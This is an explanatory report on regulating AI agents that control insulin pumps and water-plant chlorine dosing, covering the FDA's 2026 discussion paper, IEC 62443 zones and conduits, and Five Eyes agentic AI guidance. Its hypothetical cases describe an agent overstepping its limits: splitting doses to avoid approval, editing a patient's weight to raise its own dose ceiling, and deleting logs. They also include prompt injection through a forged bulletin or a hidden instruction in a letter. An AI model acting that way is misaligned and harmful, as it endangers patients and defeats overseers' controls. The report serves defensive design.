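On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper on devices that use AI to produce text and other open-ended output. According to the FDA's web page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The FDA also left open whether it already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. It asked 26 questions and took comments until October 19.

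The paper's main idea is to judge each function of a device on two scales. The first runs from giving information to directing a person to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how much harm would result from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the paper. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA applications, has campaigned for some of these ideas since 2024.

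| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a person to act | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises a patient with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department, or how to adjust background insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

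The insulin example shows that advice can be high-risk even when a person carries it out. The FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. A conversation can also become more directive as it goes on, so the FDA would judge a chatbot by where its conversations realistically lead, not only by its first answer.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the scales to the usual method for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Greater independence makes any given mistake more likely to cause harm because fewer people are there to catch it, but the overall probability of harm also depends on how often the software is wrong. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong outputs that nobody catches, wrong outputs reach patients at a rate of *e* × *m*. If an agent is wrong 2% of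 the time and the doctor supervising it misses a quarter of its mistakes, 0.5% of its outputs are wrong and reach patients. For an agent that works alone and is wrong 0.3% of the time, the rate is 0.3%. The first scale measures only *m*, so a device's place on it shows how much evidence about *e* the FDA should demand, not whether the device is more dangerous than a supervised one.

The scale also puts some agents that need very different safeguards in the same category. An agent that adjusts a glucose target within a doctor's limits and one that raises the pump's maximum dose would both count as acting alone. The scale for harm may separate them, but only if the reviewer considers what else the agent could do with its access.

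### Testing an agent like a doctor

The FDA is considering an approach to generative AI, which it calls competency-based evaluation, that is similar to how medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. They cannot test a doctor on every possible patient, so they test a range of skills and then supervise the doctor in practice. Under the FDA's approach, a maker would test the finished product as hospitals or patients will use it, because testing the language model alone could miss faults in the software around it.

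According to Innolitics, the proposed tests cover ten areas, several of which involve known ways an agent can send a wrong command. Testers would try to push the device outside its role, through prompt injection and other means, and would also penalize it for refusing too much. They would check its unit conversions, its adjustment of doses for weight and kidney function, and its response to implausible values. In an area specific to agents, they would check whether the agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool has failed, and stops for a human decision before taking an irreversible action.

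That last requirement needs to be more precise for drug pumps. Every dose of insulin is irreversible, and an automated system that adjusts delivery every five minutes may make 288 changes a day. Nobody could approve each one, and patients would lose most of the benefit if they had to. A sensible rule would require approval above a certain dose, or when the total over several hours passes a limit. Without a limit on the total, an agent could split a large dose into many small ones that don't need approval.

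After these tests, the maker would need to confirm that the device works with real patients or a close substitute. The options range from running it on old patient records to conducting a full clinical trial, though the FDA says a trial may not always be necessary. One option is "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside normal care but staff do not act on its output.

Shadow deployment is a good way to test a device that makes diagnoses, but it is less informative for an agent that controls a pump. Suppose the agent tends to give slightly too little insulin. During a shadow test, the patient's existing system keeps blood sugar under control, so each of the agent's suggestions starts from a good reading and looks only slightly wrong. If the agent were in charge, its small errors would build up. Makers can check for this buildup with a simulated patient whose blood sugar responds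 to the agent's own doses. In 2008, the FDA accepted a computer model of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for automated insulin systems.

### Accepting more uncertainty before sale

Most controversially, the FDA asked whether it should accept less certainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asked whether a supervisory AI could do some of this work. ARPA-H has asked Stanford to build a similar system.

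Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. A study before sale covers one version of the software in one group of patients, and its cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers the patients who actually use the device and continues when the software changes. Innolitics would profit from selling this kind of monitoring, but its statistical argument is sound. If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial has a severe overdose, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. At that rate, there would be 150 severe overdoses among 50,000 users.

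Monitoring would make the pattern clear only after those 150 people had been injured. Tandem's faulty phone app, for example, injured people within weeks of its release. Reviewing samples is also a weak defence against rare mistakes, because clinicians who check 1% of an agent's commands have a 99% chance of missing any single bad one. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would usually be too late with drugs that act within minutes.

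The exchange is easier to defend if few patients are exposed while the uncertainty is high. At the same rate of 3 in 1,000, a first release to 500 patients would lead to one or two overdoses. The exchange is also easier to defend if the agent can only move a target within narrow limits, because those limits cap the harm from anything the trial missed.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go far in this direction. Existing guidance allows the agency to use data collected after sale to resolve some remaining questions about whether a device works, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers for the monitoring it describes, though its ideas for testing before sale seem to fit the current system.

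### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. This is slow for software that improves every few months. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, so the manufacturer can make them without a new submission. Congress wrote these plans into law at the end of 2022. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of each planned change, a method for carrying it out and testing it, and an assessment of its effects.

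Suppose the maker of a dosing program wants to retrain it each year on new patient data. The plan could specify the type of data, the tests and the scores the new version must reach. The maker can release the new version if it passes; otherwise, the old one stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as treating children for the first time, would still need FDA review.

AI agents fit this arrangement less well because the maker may not know what the next language model will be like. Hall Render points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify fully in advance. A plan could specify the tests without specifying the model, but tests that were thorough for one model may miss new faults in another. The arrangement suits small changes better, such as a revised instruction to the agent, and also agents whose doses come from a separate set of fixed rules.

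The maker also cannot follow a plan if the company that supplies its language model changes the model without notice. The FDA asked how makers should detect such changes. It also suggested that model developers could file confidential information with the agency, such as known failures, test results and promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications, though this would not mean the FDA had approved the model. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA acknowledged that developers have little incentive to disclose this information. A device maker can protect itself more directly by buying access to a fixed version of the model.

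### What the comments asked for

*GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. The Chamber argues that without them, two makers could describe similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for judging either. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risks.

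That criticism is fair. An agent that changes a pump's glucose target might count as acting alone because no doctor approves the change, or as supervised because a doctor set the range in advance, and the amount of testing could depend on which. The Chamber also wants to keep the scales separate from the legal classes, so that a high-risk position would not automatically put a device in class III. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained how the scales relate to those classes.

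The Chamber and the FDA differ more clearly over patients. The FDA is considering whether devices for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an output. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on how the output is used, since information for a future appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a drug immediately. For insulin pumps, the Chamber has a point, because someone who has managed diabetes for 20 years may catch a wrong dose that a nurse from another ward would miss. But a newly diagnosed patient may not, and both could use the same device, so the maker should test it with people who know little about dosing.

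Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for the agent's general behaviour, which a hospital has no practical way to test fully. It is less convincing for the local installation, because only the hospital knows which pumps it has connected, who can send the agent messages, and whether the nurses have practised taking over.

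Commenters were similarly divided when the FDA asked earlier about monitoring medical AI of all kinds. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules. If the FDA now accepts more uncertainty before sale, the companies' position will be harder to defend, because patients would be accepting that uncertainty in return for extra monitoring.

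Firm rules may be a long way off. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would help the FDA develop future guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. For earlier kinds of medical AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. In the meantime it made policy case by case, accepting the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. The FDA could do the same for agents. ARPA-H's heart-care teams have to apply to the agency by September 2028, and its decisions on their applications may settle more questions than the guidance does. Few precedents exist so far. MedTech Dive found no device on the market that uses generative AI in a regulated way, although Innolitics counts UpDoc's supervised software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as one.

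### Three agents connected to a pump

The FDA's powers are strongest over an agent that a company sells for medical use and weakest over one that a patient connects at home, even though both could pose the same danger to the patient.

An agent sold to manage an insulin pump is a medical device because the company markets it for a medical purpose. If it calculates doses and commands the pump, it fits the description of a glycemic controller, so the company would need clinical data, a cleared sensor and a cleared pump. The company would also have to meet section 524B. The FDA could rule out the quick 510(k) route by deciding that a language model raises safety questions that Control-IQ did not. FDA review would be easier if fixed rules calculated the dose and the language model only talked to the patient.

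The FDA's category for pumps covers drugs in general, but its category for dosing software covers only blood sugar control. So a company whose agent adjusted a blood-pressure drug in intensive care would have to find another suitable category or ask for a new one.

The rules apply less clearly to a hospital that builds its own agent. Software that commands a pump has a medical purpose no matter who wrote it. But the duties in section 524B fall on whoever submits an application to the FDA, and a hospital that does not plan to sell its agent may never submit one. US law also exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make solely for their own practice, and so from filing a 510(k). It is unclear how far that exemption protects a large hospital company.

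The hospital might also argue that it is providing care rather than making a product. In March 2025 a federal court in Texas accepted a similar argument about tests that laboratories develop and run themselves, and struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate them as devices. The argument is weaker for software, because Congress has listed the kinds of medical software that are not devices, and a program that controls a pump is not on the list. Even if the FDA has authority, it may not learn about the agent until a patient is hurt. Hospitals must then report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but even then staff might name only the pump.

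The rules for the pump itself provide a more practical check. An alternate controller enabled pump accepts commands only from software that has paired with it securely, and its maker has a procedure for checking that partners use the connection correctly. The maker can therefore refuse to connect a hospital's untested agent. This check doesn't stop an agent that works through a system already connected to the pump. Many hospital pumps can load a doctor's order from the patient's electronic record, and a nurse then checks it and starts the infusion. An agent that can edit the record could change the dose without connecting to the pump, and the nurse's check would be the last safeguard.

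A general assistant that a patient links to an insulin pump is the hardest case for the FDA. The assistant's developer sells it for general use, so it is probably not a device maker, even if it knows that some customers have diabetes. It would become one if it advertised the assistant for insulin dosing or built a connection specifically for pumps, and so would anyone else who sold such a connection. The FDA's rules are mainly for companies, so a patient who sets up a connection alone is much harder to regulate, as the agency found with home-built insulin systems.

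Secure pairing may not help here either, because some assistants can operate a phone through its screen, as a person would. If the patient lets one use the pump's official app, the pump receives an authenticated command from a paired phone, and neither set of special controls requires the pump to check whether a person entered it. The FDA could still act through the pump's maker, which has to identify and control the hazards of its own system. For a large dose, the maker could require the patient to press a button on the pump itself, which an assistant on a phone cannot do.

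## What does IEC 62443 require, and where would an agent fit?

In the United States, no agency like the FDA has to approve an industrial controller before a water plant can buy one. Plants and their suppliers mostly rely on standards instead, and the main one for security is the IEC 62443 series. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional association, set up a committee on the subject in 2002 and now develops the series with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards organisation.

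### Owners, integrators and suppliers

IEC 62443 is a series of documents for three kinds of organisation. The asset owner, such as a water utility, runs the plant. The service provider installs or maintains the control system, and a provider that assembles the system is called an integrator. The product supplier makes components such as PLCs. Five parts of the series matter most for an AI agent.

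| Part | Mainly for | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2-1 | Asset owner | Running a security programme at the plant |
| 3-2 | Asset owner and integrator | Dividing the system, assessing risk and setting targets |
| 3-3 | Integrator | Technical requirements for a whole control system |
| 4-1 | Product supplier | Developing and maintaining products securely |
| 4-2 | Product supplier | Technical requirements for a single component |

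IEC derived the component requirements in part 4-2 from the system requirements in part 3-3. Part 4-2 covers software applications as well as devices, so the maker of an agent could in principle have the agent assessed against it. The assessor would check whether the agent identifies its users and keeps logs, but not whether it chooses good setpoints.

An agent also involves companies that don't fit neatly into these roles. Its vendor is a product supplier, and is also a service provider if its staff maintain the agent remotely. The company that runs the underlying language model may never deal with the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore recommend that owners use contracts to establish where the model runs, how the vendor may use the plant's data, and when the operator can turn the AI features off. They also want vendors to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, which an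 ordinary notice about a security weakness might not cover.

### Zones and security levels

Part 3-2 (IEC, 2020) requires the owner and integrator to define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each and set its target security level, and document the resulting requirements. A zone is a group of assets with shared security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones.

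IEC 62443 requires every asset in a control system to belong to a zone (Cisco, 2022). A zone can be as small as one device, according to Control Global's *IEC 62443 and zero trust*. An agent that can change a setpoint is in effect part of the control system, even if it runs in a distant data centre, so it needs a zone too. Giving it its own makes sense because probably nothing else at the plant both reads outside text and sends commands.

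Part 3-3 (IEC, 2013) groups the technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. They cover who is using the system, what each user may do, whether software and data remain intact, who can read information, where data may flow, how quickly staff can respond to a violation, and whether the system stays available.

How much each heading demands depends on the security level (SL), which describes the kind of violation that a zone should resist:

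1. Casual or accidental violations.
2. Deliberate attacks with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation.
3. Deliberate attacks with sophisticated methods, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control and moderate motivation.
4. Deliberate attacks with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control and high motivation.

PLCnext's *Foundational Requirements (FR) and System Requirements (SR)*, the documentation for a family of PLCs, shows how the requirements increase with security level. For confidentiality, level 1 requires protection for any information that only some users may read. Levels 2 and 3 add protection in storage and on untrusted networks, and level 4 adds protection across zone boundaries. A higher level therefore means more protective features, but not that anyone has measured a lower chance of a successful attack.

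IEC 62443 uses security levels in three forms. The target level (SL-T) is what the owner decides a zone needs. The capability level (SL-C) is what a product or system can provide when properly configured, and the achieved level (SL-A) is what the installed system actually provides. Each can be a list of seven numbers, one for each foundational requirement, because a zone may need strict limits on data flow but little confidentiality.

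Like NIST's rule on safety, part 3-3 limits what security measures may do. They should not be able to cause the loss of essential services, including emergency procedures, according to the text posted online by BIS, India's standards bureau. A command filter meant for an agent would break that rule if it also blocked an operator responding to a chlorine leak.

### When the standard is binding

IEC publishes its standards as recommendations, according to the foreword to its *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025). It does not certify products, but independent companies do. The standard usually becomes binding through a contract. A utility that writes "SL-C 2" into a purchase order can reject a PLC that does not meet that level, or claim damages.

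Laws for particular industries may set separate rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory security standards, known as CIP, for equipment that supports the main electricity grid. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) treats IEC 62443 as a fixed base and rules like CIP as a layer that changes with the industry. Medam and Quinelato point out that CIP duties depend on a system's official category, so a large battery doesn't acquire the stricter duties just by storing power for the grid. Federal law requires water utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, but it does not require them to follow IEC 62443.

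The standard may soon matter more in Europe. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, due to apply in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for most products that contain software. European standards bodies are revising part 4-2, and Greece's standards organisation, ELOT, lists the draft as *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026). If the European Commission recognises the revised text under the Act, a maker that follows it can presume that it meets the legal requirements the text covers. The standard would still be voluntary, but a maker that didn't follow it would have to prove compliance another way.

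### What the recent editions have on AI

The current parts 3-2, 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2, which IEC published between 2013 and 2020, have no requirements written for language-model agents. The closest document is part 1-6, from December 2025, on the industrial internet of things, meaning plant equipment with new network links and often some functions in the cloud. Part 1-6 explains that a function once in one device may now be spread over several, so owners should decide which zone each function belongs in. This advice is useful for an agent, which may read data in one place, run its model in another and issue commands in a third. The document also covers risk assessment, effects on safety-related zones and contracts with cloud companies. It is provisional, and IEC will withdraw it automatically after four years.

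*Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, ISA's position paper of November 2025, lists prompt injection and "excessive agency" among the new dangers and acknowledges that industrial AI has no well-established assurance regime. It proposes building on ISA's existing standards, including IEC 62443, as one would expect from an organisation that develops and teaches them. But it doesn't explain which requirement would deal with an agent that follows a hidden instruction. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly found that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems.

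Rudy Belliardi, the secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial automation, described the committee's work to a NIST workshop in May 2026. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) lists forthcoming editions of most parts of IEC 62443 and a new series, IEC 63718, on industrial agents. The first of the new series' five initial parts is in progress, and the other four are in preparation.

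Speaking personally, not for IEC, Belliardi also explained why agents strain the existing approach. Classical security assumes fixed roles, risks engineers can estimate, and incidents they can reproduce. An agent can change roles and give different outputs for the same input, and investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident it causes. Belliardi concluded that security standards for factories that rely heavily on AI are more urgent than safety standards, and that work on them is further behind.

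These problems are much worse if the agent is inside the control system than if it is outside and has to send requests through a filter. Even if engineers can never reproduce the agent's reasoning, they can reproduce what the filter did with a request for 1.4 milligrams of chlorine, because a simple program gives the same answer to the same request every time.

### A small water plant

Suppose a town of 5,000 people has one water plant. A PLC runs a well pump and a dosing pump, which adds chlorine to keep the level in the water leaving the plant at a setpoint, usually 1.2 milligrams per litre. Chlorine kills germs but breaks down in the pipes, faster in warm weather, so the operators adjust the setpoint through the year. The town wants an agent to adjust it, using weather forecasts, laboratory results and messages from the state health department. A formula could do part of the job, and CISA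 and ASD's ACSC advise owners to check whether an established tool would be enough before they choose AI.

The integrator divides the plant into four zones:

- The control zone contains the PLC, the pumps, the main sensors, the operators' screen and a command filter.
- The safety zone contains a second chlorine sensor and a relay that stops both pumps if the level passes 3 milligrams per litre. Functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 and 61511 deal with equipment of this kind.
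- The agent zone contains the agent and a copy of the plant's readings.
- The office zone contains email, billing and the internet connection.

Readings travel from the control zone to the agent zone through a data diode, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. The agent receives messages and laboratory results from the office. The office has no conduit to the control zone, and no other zone can send commands to the safety zone.

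One conduit runs from the agent zone to the control zone, and it carries only requests to change the chlorine setpoint. The filter accepts values from 0.8 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. Each change can be no more than 0.1, and changes must be at least two hours apart. Moving from 1.2 to either limit takes at least four changes and six hours, which gives an operator most of a shift to notice the changes.

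| Foundational requirement | Choice at the water plant |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification and authentication control | The agent has its own account, which no person or other program uses |
| 2. Use control | The account can request one setpoint, within the range, step and timing above |
| 3. System integrity | The filter rejects badly formed or expired requests, and a key switch blocks changes to the PLC's program |
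| 4. Data confidentiality | The agent's copy contains readings but no network plans or PLC programs |
| 5. Restricted data flow | Readings leave through the diode, and requests have only one way in |
| 6. Timely response to events | A separate machine logs every request and alerts an operator after three refusals |
| 7. Resource availability | The PLC keeps running on its last accepted setpoint if the agent or the filter stops |

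The first two requirements both involve the agent's account, but Medam and Quinelato show that they have to be separate because a login check cannot tell a request to read a value from a request to write one. If the town checked only the agent's identity, the agent could write to anything the PLC exposes, including the pump controls. An old PLC that accepts commands from any sender cannot meet the identification requirement itself, so Medam and Quinelato move the check to the conduit.

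The same problem shows how the three forms of security level work together. Recent attackers got into water systems by simple methods, using default passwords and exposed controllers, so the town might set a target of 2 for most requirements. It might choose 3 for data flow, because separation is the plant's main protection, and 1 for confidentiality, because chlorine readings are not very secret. The control zone's target, in the order of the table, is then (2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2). If the old PLC has no login, its capability for identification is 0. A filter and firewall that check every sender can still raise the zone's achieved level to 2, provided nothing else can reach the PLC.

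IEC 62443 leaves most of this translation to the integrator. Medam and Quinelato report that there is little published guidance on building conduits, so they worked through an example on paper for a car factory and derived 23 access rules from 37 threats. Three of these rules had no equivalent in the standards they used. One kind refuses any user whose role nobody has classified. Such a rule would suit a water plant, where the list of roles may include operators, engineers and contractors but not an AI agent. The agent should have no access until somebody classifies its role.

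### Two sets of government advice

Government agencies would question the conduit for setpoint requests more than any other part of this design. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing access back in, because such access would make the AI system a permanent route for attackers. The data diode follows this advice, but the setpoint conduit carries requests from the AI back into the plant.

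The integrator can reduce the problem by making the filter fetch the requests. The agent leaves each request in a mailbox in its own zone, and the filter checks the mailbox every few minutes over a connection it opens itself. No outside computer can then start a connection to the control zone. The requests still carry information into the control zone, so the filter has to handle hostile input correctly. If the agent only recommended a value and an operator typed it in, the plant would not need the conduit.

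The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This risk is smaller at the water plant than in a fast process, since the filter spreads any large change over hours. But the slow pace also weakens the case for letting the agent act alone. If the setpoint changes a few times a week, an operator can approve each change in under a minute, so the town gains very little by skipping approval. The case for autonomy is stronger where decisions are frequent, as with the Korean air handler.

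The plant could easily follow two more recommendations from CISA and ASD's ACSC. The first is that every AI-enabled process be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with owners setting performance thresholds for when that happens. The PLC already controls the chlorine, so the town only has to decide when to stop accepting the agent's requests. The second is that the AI have its own identity in the logs, distinct from that of any person or ordinary machine. If the agent worked through an operator's screen under the operator's login, the logs would not show whether the agent or the operator had acted.

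The agencies' firmest view is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because they can invent plausible but false information. Better models may do this less often, but the town would still need evidence of how often its agent is wrong about chlorine, and nobody has published such figures for any water plant. Which decisions count as safety decisions is less clear. Choosing a chlorine setpoint looks like one, because too little chlorine lets germs survive. The design tries to avoid the problem by having people set the range and letting the agent choose only within it, which works as long as every value in the range is safe.

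CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026), written with the FBI and three US government departments, gives more general advice on applying zero trust to industrial equipment. Under zero trust, being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. The system checks each request by identity, context and risk, and its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. CISA and its partners warn that plants cannot simply copy the methods of office networks.

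Several of these recommendations could apply to an agent with little change. Plants can set read and write permission for each data point in a PLC, so the agent could read the tower's water level but not change it. They can also grant powerful access only when someone needs it, as operators often do for vendors who connect remotely. If the town's agent could send requests only while an operator was on duty, say 40 hours a week, it would have no write access for 76% of the time. The agent could not respond to a heatwave on a Sunday, but the operators could set a cautious value on Friday.

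CISA and its partners also insist that operators have a documented way past the security controls in an emergency, through special accounts that expire and leave a thorough record. They generally prefer digital signatures to full encryption inside a plant, because an expired certificate is then less likely to halt operations. In the water plant, the operators' screen must therefore be able to set the chlorine level even if the filter has crashed or the agent's vendor has let a certificate lapse.

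### When a trusted component is wrong

Security levels 2 to 4 grade attackers by their skill, resources and motivation. An agent makes that scale less reliable, because an attacker can use the agent's knowledge of industrial control instead of having their own. For example, an attacker who wants to change the town's chlorine could send the office an email that looks like a health department bulletin. Even if the town built its boundary to resist experts, a beginner can still get as far as the agent's permissions allow.

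A mistaken agent is even harder to place in the standard, because there is no attacker to grade. Level 1 covers accidents, and the draft definition of security that Belliardi quotes includes freedom from "unauthorized or accidental change". But an agent that chooses a bad setpoint has permission to change it and does so deliberately. This could happen even if every component were certified and worked exactly as its certificate describes.

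Invented figures for the town show how this could happen. Suppose chlorine in the pipes decays exponentially, so that a starting level *C*₀ falls to *C*₀ × e^(−*kt*) after *t* days. Water takes three days to reach the farthest tap, where the town wants at least 0.2 milligrams per litre. In winter, with *k* at 0.2 per day, a setpoint of 0.8 leaves 0.44 at that tap. In August, with *k* at 0.5, the same setpoint leaves only 0.18. The filter would accept 0.8 on both days, whether the agent had believed a forged bulletin or misread a laboratory report. The integrator could not have worked out from any security level that the lowest safe setpoint in August is about 0.9.

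Defenders of the standard can reasonably reply that zones and limited permissions contain a bad command whatever caused it. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the strongest controls belong in the conduits, so that an attacker who has taken over a less secure zone cannot easily move into a more secure one. CISA and its partners extend the argument beyond outside attackers, writing that segmentation limits the damage from "a cyber or operational incident" and protects against internal misuse as well as outside threats. Use control also limits people who have already logged in, so it too covers more than outsiders.

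The water plant example largely supports this. If the forged bulletin told the agent to turn off the chlorine, or to raise it to 10 milligrams per litre, the filter would block the command. This greatly reduces the harm the agent could do. In August, it could at worst leave the farthest tap 0.02 milligrams per litre below the town's minimum, whereas with an operator's full access it could leave the water with no chlorine at all.

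Containment depends on somebody choosing the right limits, which takes more knowledge of chlorine than of security. It also applies to one plant at a time, so a town's assessment of its own zones would not cover the chance that every plant with the same agent lowers its chlorine in the same week. A state regulator or the agent's vendor would have to assess that risk.

The owner of a single plant can adapt the risk assessment in part 3-2 without waiting for a new edition. For the agent's conduit, the town can assume that the agent will at some point send the most harmful series of commands that the filter accepts, and so set the likelihood of a harmful command to 1. The town can then lower the risk only by reducing the consequences. In this case, it would find the August problem during the assessment and raise the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.9 for the summer.

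## What should an agent be permitted to do, and who decides?

The water plant's owner found the August problem by assuming the agent would send the most harmful series of commands the filter accepts. The agent's permissions determine how harmful that series can be. They are also easier to check than the agent's judgment, because an engineer can read a list of permitted commands and work out the worst result.

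### The May 2026 guidance

Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published the advice on May 1, 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it the alliance's first cyber security guidance specifically on AI agents.

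The guidance mainly concerns agents in ordinary computer systems. Its advice on low-risk tasks, taken literally, rules out an agent that doses insulin or chlorine, but it also covers how organisations should handle high-impact actions. A hospital could apply the advice on high-impact actions to an agent that controls a pump, as long as it acknowledges that it is going further than the agencies recommend.

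The guidance includes an invented case about a purchasing agent. To save effort, a company gives the agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. In another case, someone outside the IT department asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to change almost any file. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage in both cases, even if the agent had been just as easy to deceive.

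The agencies conclude that organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly, and should put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency. Reversibility means that people can undo what the agent did, while containment limits how much it can do. Offices can often use both. Physical equipment has to rely mainly on containment, because nobody can take back a dose of insulin. Engineers can make some changes reversible by slowing them down, as the water plant's filter does.

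NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have since added ten voluntary practices for responding after an agent goes wrong, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

### From advice to permissions

The Five Eyes agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register that ties it to a role. Systems should refuse any agent or key not in the register. NIST is also working on agent identity, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in its series on the subject. A separate identity keeps logs clear and lets a hospital shut out an agent without affecting staff. If the agent shares a nurse's login, the hospital cannot shut it out without also shutting out the nurse.

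The next principle is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The five degrees of access give a hospital a way to apply it. This is one possible scheme for an agent that works with an insulin pump:

| Degree of access | What the agent gets | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read data | One patient's glucose and pump records, at most once every five minutes | The hospital, under a standing rule |
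| 2. Recommend | Suggested doses, which go to a named doctor | The treating doctor |
| 3. Change a setpoint within limits | A glucose target inside the doctor's range, for 24 hours at a time | The treating doctor, for each patient |
| 4. Command the actuator | Extra doses through a command filter, for one shift at a time | The treating doctor, after the hospital's safety committee has accepted the agent for this use |
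| 5. Change the program or safety limits | Nothing | Nobody; the pump's maker and the hospital's engineers keep this power |

The agent's vendor is not in the last column because it earns more when hospitals use the agent more widely. It should still supply the test results, since it knows the agent best.

Permissions in this scheme expire because circumstances change. The Five Eyes agencies recommend credentials that stop working when the job is done, and they warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts up, since an attacker can exploit an old approval. Even without an attacker, an agent's permission to command a hospital pump should end as soon as a nurse moves the pump to another patient.

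The agent should also have a fixed list of typed commands, which have named fields that each accept only one kind of value. An order for insulin might have fields for the patient, the drug, the number of units and the expiry time, with no space for free text. The filter can then reject a number written in a form that the pump might misread, such as the ".2" that caused the Omnipod recall. The list is useless if it includes a general tool that can send the pump any message.

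Finally, the agent must have no power over its own limits or logs. The Five Eyes agencies would forbid agents to change their own privileges, keep them from writing to logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Indirect ways of changing a limit are harder to spot. Suppose the filter calculates a patient's maximum dose from the weight in the electronic record, and the agent can edit the record. If the agent entered 80 kilograms for a child who weighs 20, it would quadruple its own limit. The engineer therefore has to trace where each limit gets its numbers and make sure the agent cannot change any of them.

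The agencies also suggest giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". A hospital could let one agent read referral letters and messages, and pass only numbers and fixed codes to a second agent that orders doses. A hidden instruction in a letter could still make the first agent report a false patient weight, but it could not reach the second agent as an instruction.

### An insulin example

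This invented example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and is not medical advice. A hospital lets an agent order extra insulin for one patient through a pump. The pump also delivers background insulin, which the agent cannot change or stop. A filter limits the agent to 10 units per dose and six requests an hour.

If a lost decimal point turns an agent's request for 1.2 units into a request for 12, the limit on each dose blocks it.

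Later, the patient's blood sugar is slow to fall, and the agent orders 3 units at 2:00, 2:15, 2:30 and 2:45. Each dose is well below 10 units, and four requests are within the hourly allowance, so the filter passes them all. The patient receives 12 units within an hour, the amount the filter refused earlier. The agent does not wait for its earlier commands to take effect, and neither did the agent at the Korean air-handling plant.

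To stop this, the filter needs a limit on active insulin, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still working. Suppose that the effect of a dose fades in a straight line over four hours. A dose of *D* units then has *D* × (1 − *t*/4) units still active after *t* hours. Real insulin fades along a curve, but the principle is the same. With a limit of 10 active units, the filter would treat the four orders like this:

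| Time | Active before the order | Active if the pump delivers it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | 0 | 3.0 | Delivered |
| 2:15 | 2.8 | 5.8 | Delivered |
| 2:30 | 5.4 | 8.4 | Delivered |
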